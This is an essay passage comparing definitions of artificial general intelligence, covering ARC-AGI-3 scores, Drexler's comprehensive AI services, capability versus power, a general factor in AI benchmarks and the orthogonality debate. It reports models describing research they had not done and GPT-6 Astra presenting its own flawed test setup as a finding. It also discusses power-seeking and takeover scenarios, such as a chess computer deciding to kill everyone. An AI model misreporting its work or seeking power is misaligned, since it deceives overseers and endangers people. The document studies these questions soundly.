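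The adapted setup, by contrast, contains no information about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, as the human testers could keep theirs. OpenAI had already found in July that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history.

GPT-6 Astra's detailed results also point to memory. In the adapted setup it scored at least 96.7% however much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. In the standard setup it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but 17.5% with a little reasoning. A likely explanation is that a model with no private reasoning has to put its thinking into the visible reply, which the standard setup keeps.

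*ARC-AGI-3* argued against custom setups with an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. A harness from Duke University raised the model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. The paper concludes that strategies built for known games don't carry over to new ones. But the game with the big gain isn't one of the three that the paper says the harness builders targeted, and the harness worked largely by letting the model search its own history with code. In hindsight, the experiment looks like an early sign that memory was holding the models back.

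So the adapted score is a fair measure of the model together with its memory, and the standard score of how well a model does with only its own notes. The choice of setup can change the ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's main table, where the setup isn't given, Fable scored 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2's 100%.

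### Do the systems learn efficiently?

ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need much more exploration than a person. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A lookup table couldn't have achieved this, because the scored games are private and deliberately unlike the public ones.

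The test counts only actions, though, not thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost roughly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved. That difference matters more on Wang's definition, which makes limited resources part of intelligence, than on Chollet's.

The test also leaves out what a model learned beforehand. If a developer trains a model on thousands of invented games in the same style, the model will need less experience in the test because it starts with more relevant priors. Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together, so it would count both against the model, while the game score counts only moves made in the game. Keeping the games private limits this problem but doesn't remove it, since a model can prepare for a style of game without seeing the actual games. In the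 foundation's 2026 competition, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though on a different set of private games.

Human testers also bring prior experience, including decades of life and probably some video games. It is therefore reasonable to compare a trained model with an adult to see which adapts faster now, but this comparison doesn't measure how efficient the model's training was.

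ARC Prize doesn't treat the result as proof of AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Learning to run a company, Ngo's example, has none of these simplifying features. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal says it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

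The scores are good evidence that frontier models can now learn small, unfamiliar environments from very little interaction, provided they can remember their own reasoning. This ability goes beyond skill at a known task, but it is still much narrower than efficient learning across everything people do.

### Ranking the Specialist and the Clerk

You could compare the two invented systems on Chollet's measure by giving each a new kind of work and a few examples. The Specialist would fail, and the Clerk would rank higher only if it could learn the work. If it couldn't, both would score zero on the new task, however good they are at the old ones.

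Taken strictly, the formula may not apply to the Specialist or the Clerk. A finished system that no longer learns is a skill program, and Chollet assigns intelligence to whatever produced it. If one company made both systems with the same training method, there would be only one learning system to score. If engineers wrote the Specialist's layout rules by hand, the intelligence behind its chips would belong to the engineers.

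## The view that general intelligence is not one quantity

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, separates learning from competence, as Chollet does, but uses the distinction to question whether advanced AI has to be a single intelligent machine. He points out that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and experts intelligent for what they can do. If a drug stopped an expert from forming new memories, the expert could still solve hard problems brilliantly. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence by training a model, freezing it and releasing a version that works without learning anything more.

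### A workshop for new services

Drexler analyses AI in terms of services, which are tasks done for a client, such as translation or chip design. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so a collection of services is general if it includes the service of developing new ones. He calls such a collection "comprehensive AI services".

The switchboard that routes office requests to a thousand narrow programs fails when someone asks for a kind of work its builders didn't anticipate. Drexler's version also includes services that develop new programs. If a client needs help with an unfamiliar customs form, one service works out what the client wants and asks about anything unclear. Other services design, build and test a program to read the form, and others monitor and upgrade it. None of these services has to be able to do the others' work, and the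 finished form-reader can't build anything.

A service that can develop any other service is arguably a general intelligence under another name. Drexler more or less agrees, since his report's subtitle is "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence". You could even score the whole collection of services by how quickly it turns requests into working services and how few resources it uses, which would be close to Chollet's measure. So Drexler leaves room for general intelligence to be one quantity, but denies that it has to be a single entity with a will of its own.

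### Improvement and goals without a single agent

Drexler accepts Good's idea that AI could design better AI, but doesn't think this requires an ultraintelligent machine. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips. None of these tasks requires universal competence, and the Specialist already does part of one. A collection of specialised systems could produce an intelligence explosion even if none of them met Good's definition. Deciding what to try next is probably the hard part to automate, and in 2019 Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

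Drexler also disputes the common assumption that any very capable system will act as a single agent with a single set of goals. The assumption relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler replies that these conditions are very easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could conflict with the first.

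A group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. The classic example is a majority vote. Suppose three AI services rank three plans, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no utility function can represent preferences that form a loop. So a collection of agents need not behave like one agent. Drexler makes the stronger claim that a system of competing AI services can't usefully be regarded as a single agent. The example doesn't prove this, because a service assigned to settle such disagreements could impose its own ranking on the rest.

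Drexler then uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, it can be combined with the goal of translating one page quickly and cheaply. *Book Review* (2019), a discussion of Drexler's report on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a hypothetical superintelligent Google Translate that handles multilingual puns with ease but does not aim to take over the world, or even to get better at translating. For such a system, acquiring more computers is an expense. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler grants that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and preserve itself. He argues that whether a system has such a goal depends on its design and task rather than on its capability.

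I think Drexler's account refutes the argument that a machine will seek power simply because it is very intelligent. The argument still applies to any machine with an open-ended goal, and some people will want one. An owner who asks for software that makes as much money as it can, indefinitely and without supervision, is asking for more than a bounded service. Drexler's account also gives no reason to expect slower AI progress. He warned that automating AI research could bring criminal use, military instability and economic disruption sooner than people expected, and that more extreme risks could come sooner too.

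### One model, many jobs

Drexler finished the report just before large language models took off. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, says the report left readers picturing developers training a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy. Developers instead trained foundation models on very broad data and then adapted each one to many tasks.

Drexler conceded much of this in a 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He had also argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, and he now thought language models had undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". General agents looked easier to build than he had supposed,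 and he thought people would probably build them. A language model could also play the part of a dangerous agent, regardless of what has been proved about rational agents.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he kept the broader picture by treating the general model as a specialist in coordinating other systems. His example is Biomni, in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

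He also makes an argument based on training compute, which grows roughly with the square of a model's size because a bigger model also needs more data. The compute needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models a tenth as large, or 10,000 models a hundredth as large. Together, the 10,000 small models would have a hundred times as many parameters as the large one, but not a hundred times as much distinct knowledge, because many of them would have to learn the same grammar and arithmetic.

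Others expect the general model to take over the work of the specialists. Ngo anticipates unified AGIs that don't divide into modules, according to a comment reproduced on the reference page *Eric Drexler*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, describes copies of one model learning every job in the economy and pooling what they learn. Drexler had recommended similar pooling for self-driving cars, so that every car could benefit from millions of miles of driving a day, but Patel's version puts the lessons from every job into one model.

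The disagreement matters for safety because Drexler relies on rival services to criticise each other's plans. If the proposer and the critic are the same model with different instructions, they may share blind spots. Drexler answers that developers can make models differ through training as well as instructions, but this takes deliberate effort. He also points out that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities itself. Testing that model alone would badly understate what it could do with those resources.

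### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their position on the difference between what a system can do and what it can bring about. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) classes AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but still count as normal technologies. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay they published the same year, defines capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and power as the ability to modify the environment.

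The Clerk can recommend payments if a company gives it a folder of invoices, and can make them if the company also gives it the bank login. Its capability is the same in both cases, but the company has given it much more power in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes the two. It includes capabilities, such as proving theorems and writing novels, along with powers, such as ordering materials and giving people directions, which depend on where people let the system operate.

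On this view, humans owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence, and "superintelligence" stops being a coherent idea once you split it into capability and power. No level of capability, even one far above ours, puts a system out of human control by itself, because people can still decide what the system has access to. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists some ways to keep control, including auditing, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong incentives to keep AI under oversight, and want regulation to reinforce them. If they are wrong about the incentives, people could still hand over power through competition or carelessness, and distinguishing capability from power would not prevent that.

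A more basic difficulty is that some capabilities produce power. A system that completes the specified task of finding a flaw in a bank's software may obtain a login that nobody granted it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". Advice can also produce power, because a system whose advice everyone follows is powerful even if it can't act directly. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of their big decisions.

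A system's capability also depends partly on its environment. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent successor to OpenAI's o3 model that would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine. Without an internet connection, the same model might play badly.

Power in this sense resembles optimisation power in that both concern what a system brings about and both rise with money and access, which was Hanson's complaint about Yudkowsky's measure. They differ because optimisation power counts only movement towards preferred outcomes. A burst dam, for example, greatly modifies its environment without optimising anything.

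Yudkowsky gives a chess player credit for taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people can set and enforce the rules. If a system can get round the rules, its power depends largely on its optimisation power, and giving that quantity another name doesn't make the system safer. But a very intelligent system may have little power if people can enforce the rules.

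### Would anyone notice AGI?

Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that building AGI would not be a milestone. The first atomic bomb was one because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. A review on the legal site Jotwell explains the three stages in their account of how technology spreads. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion took decades for electricity and computing.

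Some work also requires permission. However capable an AI system is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society won't let it run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that OpenAI's economic definition of AGI describes the state of the world, so laboratory tests of a system couldn't settle whether it meets the definition.

They go further and say that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses. That claim was too strong for at least one business, Microsoft. According to *Why there is no AGI*, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI allowed OpenAI's board to declare that it had achieved AGI and withdraw Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. In April 2026 the companies replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032, which fits the view that AGI is a poor trigger for action.

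Slow diffusion is a good reason not to expect the whole economy to change in the month AGI arrives. It is a weaker reason to rule out a fast takeoff, because an AI company can use its models in its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology*, citing other bottlenecks such as computing costs and the need for real-world data. But they concede they could be wrong about recursive improvement, and recommend early warning systems for it. They also say it could arrive well before or well after AGI, which is consistent with Good's argument because that argument depends only on skill at machine design.

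### Specialised humans and fast learners

LeCun continued his dispute with Hassabis over whether brains are general in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with Judah Goldfeder and two others. Like Chollet's 2017 essay, the paper argues that human intelligence is specialised. Evolution fitted people for survival, so walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier than walking for computers. Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest human chess player ever, isn't objectively good at chess, since an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better.

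The example shows that human depth is limited, but generality is about breadth. Carlsen could play chess worse than a machine and still learn law, carpentry and Portuguese to a useful standard. Hassabis and Elon Musk make a stronger claim, that a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of each and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but most of those problems have no pattern, which is also the reply to Chollet's use of the no-free-lunch theorem.

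They propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system with finite resources has fewer resources for each task as the number of tasks grows, and because training on one task can harm performance on another. They therefore argue that protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AIs.

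The argument about resources works only when tasks have little in common. Suppose that learning to review contracts and learning to review insurance claims each take 100 units of training, and 80 of those units go to the same reading skills. Training two specialists separately takes 200 units, while training one system to do both takes 120. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, and that a generalist could match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different tasks to different parts of itself. Because they allow this exception, it is hard to see how a successful general model could prove them wrong.

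Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general", but their target, a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do, is general by most ordinary standards. Measuring it still requires someone to choose the new tasks, and they leave open what makes a task useful. Speed is also a cruder measure than Chollet's. If two copies of a learning system study the same examples, the copy running on chips that are twice as fast acquires the skill in half the time, though it learns no more from each example.

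Adopting this target would mean giving up the idea of one system that is already the best at everything. The claim that AI could become dangerous would still stand, because the tasks people can do include breaking into computers and designing AI systems, and a machine that met the definition could learn to do both better than anyone. Testing such a machine for danger would also be harder, since it might fail a hacking test and then learn enough to pass a few days later.

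## Whether skill and breadth rise together in current AI systems

The Specialist and the Clerk are hard to rank because one has only depth and the other has mostly breadth. Real systems may not differ in this way. If a model that beats its rivals at physics nearly always beats them at law and invoices too, then ranking models by depth or by breadth gives the same order, and the choice of definition rarely matters in practice. If abilities vary independently, a model can rank first under one definition and as mediocre under another.

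### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones, and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or g, was responsible. Researchers often measure this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts this sum's share of the variation at 40–60% for typical human tests.

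The share of variance that the main component explains depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they correlate. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give 55%, and five give 60%. Even five unrelated tests give 20%. At the same correlation, a shorter list of tests therefore makes abilities look more unified.

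A general factor (g) in test scores doesn't have to come from a general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests then share 36 on average, so people's scores on them correlate at about 0.6, even though none of the abilities is general. Godfrey Thomson raised this possibility in 1916, and psychologists still disagree about whether g causes good scores or only summarises them.

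### The general factor in AI models

Researchers look for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as the tests. Their early results conflicted. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 language models by Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor in the scores of 591 models. They preferred to call it "achievement" because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to reason about new problems.

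Most later analyses also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found it in 156 models, and Krakauer found it in a much smaller set of models with complete scores. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI found a weaker version across a wider range of benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of variance |
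|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | Principal components | About half |

Krakauer's use of only five benchmarks explains part of the difference between the last two rows, but not all of it. By the formula above, explaining 90% of the variance on five tests implies an average correlation of nearly 0.9, while explaining half the variance on a few dozen implies about 0.5. The choice of benchmarks also matters. The *ADELE technical blog* partly attributes the conflicting results to test sets that cover too little, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble a varied enough set for humans.

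Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the general factor to practical use. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale. Models evaluated on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch AI uses this method to combine 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index.

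One number per model predicts most benchmark scores well. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found patterns in the prediction errors, which would be random if models differed only in general capability. Epoch AI's component analysis suggests that one pattern is for some models to be good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The component that captures this was the largest after the general factor, though it was only borderline significant. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence its name, "Claudiness".

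### What the correlation could come from

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of AI benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Release date can produce such correlations, just as age makes shoe size correlate with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen. Epoch AI warns that some benchmarks have scores for models released as far apart as 2019 and 2025, and that models that far apart will rank the same way on almost anything.

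Newer models also tend to use more computing power and more data. In Ilić and Gignac's study, model size explained about a quarter of the variation in the general factor. Krakauer adds that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, know which benchmarks their rivals will report, and can work on all of those benchmarks at once. Any of these could cause unrelated abilities to improve together.

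Measurement error has the opposite effect. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that leaderboard scores are very noisy, and random noise makes two abilities look less related than they are.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do it all because customers want versatile models. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also supports this view, although that data might help with other tasks too.

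Today's models would rank the same whether skill and breadth are inherently linked or rise together only because developers invest in both, but the two possibilities imply different forecasts. If the link is contingent, a developer's systems would no longer gain breadth once the developer stopped investing in it.

Comparing only models of about the same age should remove most of the effect of release date. Krakauer tried this with four benchmarks. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024. Krakauer sees the fall as a sign of growing specialisation, but four models are far too few to show this, as Krakauer partly concedes. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the main component would still account for roughly 60% of the variance on average.

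### Correlated abilities can still be uneven

Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on physics and 5, 7 and 9 on doing laundry. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but all three models are bad at laundry. A general factor means that models rank in a similar order on different tasks, even if each model is much better at some tasks than others. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with extreme jaggedness. The ranking is enough to tell which of two models is more capable, but whether either counts as AGI depends on how well it does the tasks.

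Skill levels were very uneven in 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties much longer. One problem was to adapt a published calculation about a black string, a kind of elongated black hole, from five dimensions to four and solve the resulting equations numerically.

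OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems correctly at an average cost of under $3 each. The graders had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. The problems came from 11 areas of physics, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra therefore has both depth and breadth in theoretical physics calculations.

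The other agents solved 46, 34, 27 and 21 problems. Chandra and colleagues note that each of them solved a strict subset of what GPT-6 Astra solved. This was inevitable, because GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem and no agent solved it, so the result isn't evidence that the agents fall on a single scale of ability. If they did, each agent would also solve everything that weaker agents solved. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved a problem that Gemini 3.8 Flash got wrong, though it solved seven fewer overall. Each agent had only one attempt, so this could be luck.

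Physicists do a calculation only after someone has chosen a question worth asking and found a version of it that can be answered. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, AI agents are poor at both of these earlier steps, though they have no measurements.

Inc. Russia reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring this. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models 15 open scientific problems and asked for finished research. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and about 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, mostly because they described work that the model hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 papers that passed the honesty check, but it was also the judge. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time.

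### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made from real freelance jobs. A Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), describes how it works. The test uses 240 jobs from the platform Upwork that took people 29 hours each on average. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and professionals judge whether its work is as good as the freelancer's. The jobs don't include physical work, conversations with clients or projects that last for months.

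In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the jobs to that standard (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. GPT-6 Astra, which is nearly perfect at physics calculations, completed 20.8%. AI does best at sound effects, logos, written reports and looking up data. It does worst when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

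Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that needed judgement. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

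Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task.

That result sounds worse than it is, partly because Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered. It had already removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. A model also passes a task only if it meets every requirement. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. At 99%, it will meet all of them 82% of the time.

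A small gain in reliability can therefore greatly increase the number of tasks a model passes. This may partly explain why Claude Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many freelance jobs as Fable 5.1, which completed 17.9%. It also means that depth and breadth aren't entirely separate measurements, since any gain in depth that takes tasks past the pass mark also increases measured breadth.

AI systems also succeed at fewer tasks when the required quality is higher. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9. Models from late 2025 reached a 7, good enough for a manager to use without edits, on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50% for tasks of any length.

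In these results, GPT-6 Astra is at least as good as world experts at physics calculations but far below human level at freelance jobs. How capable it is overall therefore depends on which tasks the definition counts.

### Do the rankings agree?

Models' rankings vary less across tests than their scores do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top of Epoch AI's index, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied behind them. The same two models led on the Remote Labor Index, with scores of 20.8% and 21.3%, compared with 17.1% and 17.9% for the other two. Four models with small gaps between them are weak evidence, but this is the pattern we would expect from a general factor, even on work that looks very different from a benchmark.

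Results on individual tests fit this pattern less well. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compares two models released in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was 12 points ahead on a test of scientific research, while Fable 5.1 was about 8 points ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. It found similar unevenness in a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering.

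The choice of definition makes little difference when comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because the newer model is better at nearly everything. It matters much more for two leading models released in the same month, which have similar general capability and differ mostly in specialisation.

The benchmarks may also be biased in what they cover. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them. If so, the general factor may partly reflect skill at clear-cut tasks, and could be weaker across the messier work that most people do.

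### Single-purpose systems and general models

Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero and AlphaFold, are highly skilled but have almost no breadth. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its training method was fairly general, but each game needed a separately trained network that could play only that game.

General models have begun to overtake specialised systems on some tasks. Early on, training on ordinary web text let language models beat programs built for particular language tasks. The same may now be happening in robotics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. That put it ahead of most systems built to control robots. *Fable 5.2 is the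 New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model has improved even at robotics tasks it was never explicitly trained on.

The same underlying model, in a version called Mythos 5.2, found a new way to predict the structure of capsids, the protein shells that can carry gene therapies into cells. It accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted. This shows a general model doing useful work in a field where specialised systems used to have no competition, though it doesn't show that the model would beat AlphaFold at the task AlphaFold was built for.

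These gains are uneven too. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine general models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano. None of the nine got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total.

### What would show that they are separable

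AlphaZero plays a few board games very well and does nothing else, which shows that a system can be highly skilled without being broad. General models already have many abilities that could improve one another, so we can't infer from AlphaZero whether skill and breadth increase separately in them.

An experiment could test whether greater skill in one field brings greater breadth. A developer would make two copies of a general model, train one intensively on chip layout, and test both on subjects chosen in advance that have no obvious connection with chips. If the trained copy became superhuman at layout but did no better than the other at anything else, its depth would have risen without its breadth. If it also improved at law and biology, that would be evidence for Epoch AI's deep world. Because the copies start out identical, neither release date nor size could explain a difference between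 them.

The developer could also run the reverse experiment, training a copy to an ordinary standard in hundreds of new subjects and checking whether it improved in the subjects it was already best at. If it didn't, breadth would have risen without depth, and the copy would look rather like the Clerk.

Epoch AI suggests an easier test, finding a benchmark for something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. A weak correlation would be evidence for the contingent world. But only the developers know what their models saw in training, so outsiders can't be sure that a task is unusual.

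## Whether the argument for existential risk uses two meanings of intelligence

If skill and breadth can occur separately, an argument that starts with one sense of "intelligence" and ends with another may fail. Müller and Cannon raise this kind of objection to the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning here a risk of human extinction. In their reconstruction, the argument's two premises are the "singularity claim", that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis.

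They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A similar argument is that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Both premises are true if "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second, but the conclusion doesn't follow, and it is false because crows have black feathers.

Both meanings of "intelligence" come from Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he set out the orthogonality thesis, he takes intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", or skill at finding means to a given end. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis in *General purpose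 intelligence*, says "efficiency" would be a better word for this second meaning.

Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would cover only the instrumental part, and a superintelligence's other abilities might still affect its goals. This answers the objection that the thesis covers both kinds of intelligence because one includes the other.

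### If both premises mean general intelligence

People can think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about making paperclips could wonder whether that was worthwhile, and stop. Müller and Cannon expect that an intellect far beyond ours could do the same, which makes the orthogonality thesis doubtful for general intelligence.

A defender of the argument could say that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, that they can but wouldn't, that they would reflect but never revise their goals, or that they would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reject all four answers because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals.

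They also consider the view that no goal is better than any other, which would leave a superintelligence nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They argue that anyone who holds this view can call human extinction a "risk" only by their own standards, and can't even discuss those standards with someone who disagrees.

### If both premises mean instrumental intelligence

AlphaGo has superhuman instrumental intelligence at Go, but nobody thinks it could end humanity, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon call this limit its frame. The Specialist also has a frame. Its options include moving a component, but not bribing a client to accept a worse layout.

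To become dangerous, a game-playing system would have to reason outside its frame, which is the game itself. Müller and Cannon discuss an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a computer has the goal of maximising its chess performance. The computer works out that more computing power, a reliable electricity supply and its own survival would all help. It might then study its opponents' psychology and decide that killing everyone is the safest way to win.

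By that point the chess computer looks like a general intelligence. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. If the computer can think like the general, they see no reason why it would not also question its goal.

They illustrate this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary Go system with instrumental superintelligence. As they understand the standard view, the system could think that it can win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that dominating the world or killing all humans would improve its chances.

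It supposedly cannot have ten other thoughts. Some are about right and wrong, such as that winning by good play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, and that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. Others compare goals, such as that some things matter more than winning at Go and that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. Müller and Cannon think the division between the thoughts it can have and those it cannot is arbitrary.

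The line is in the wrong place even for a purely instrumental system. One of the "closed" thoughts is that world domination would involve suppressing people and might make them suffer. A system that couldn't work this out would be bad at predicting resistance, and therefore at dominating the world. Consistent goals also help a Go player, because a player whose preferences formed a loop might pay for a series of swaps and end up where it started, with less to spend on Go.

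### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental.

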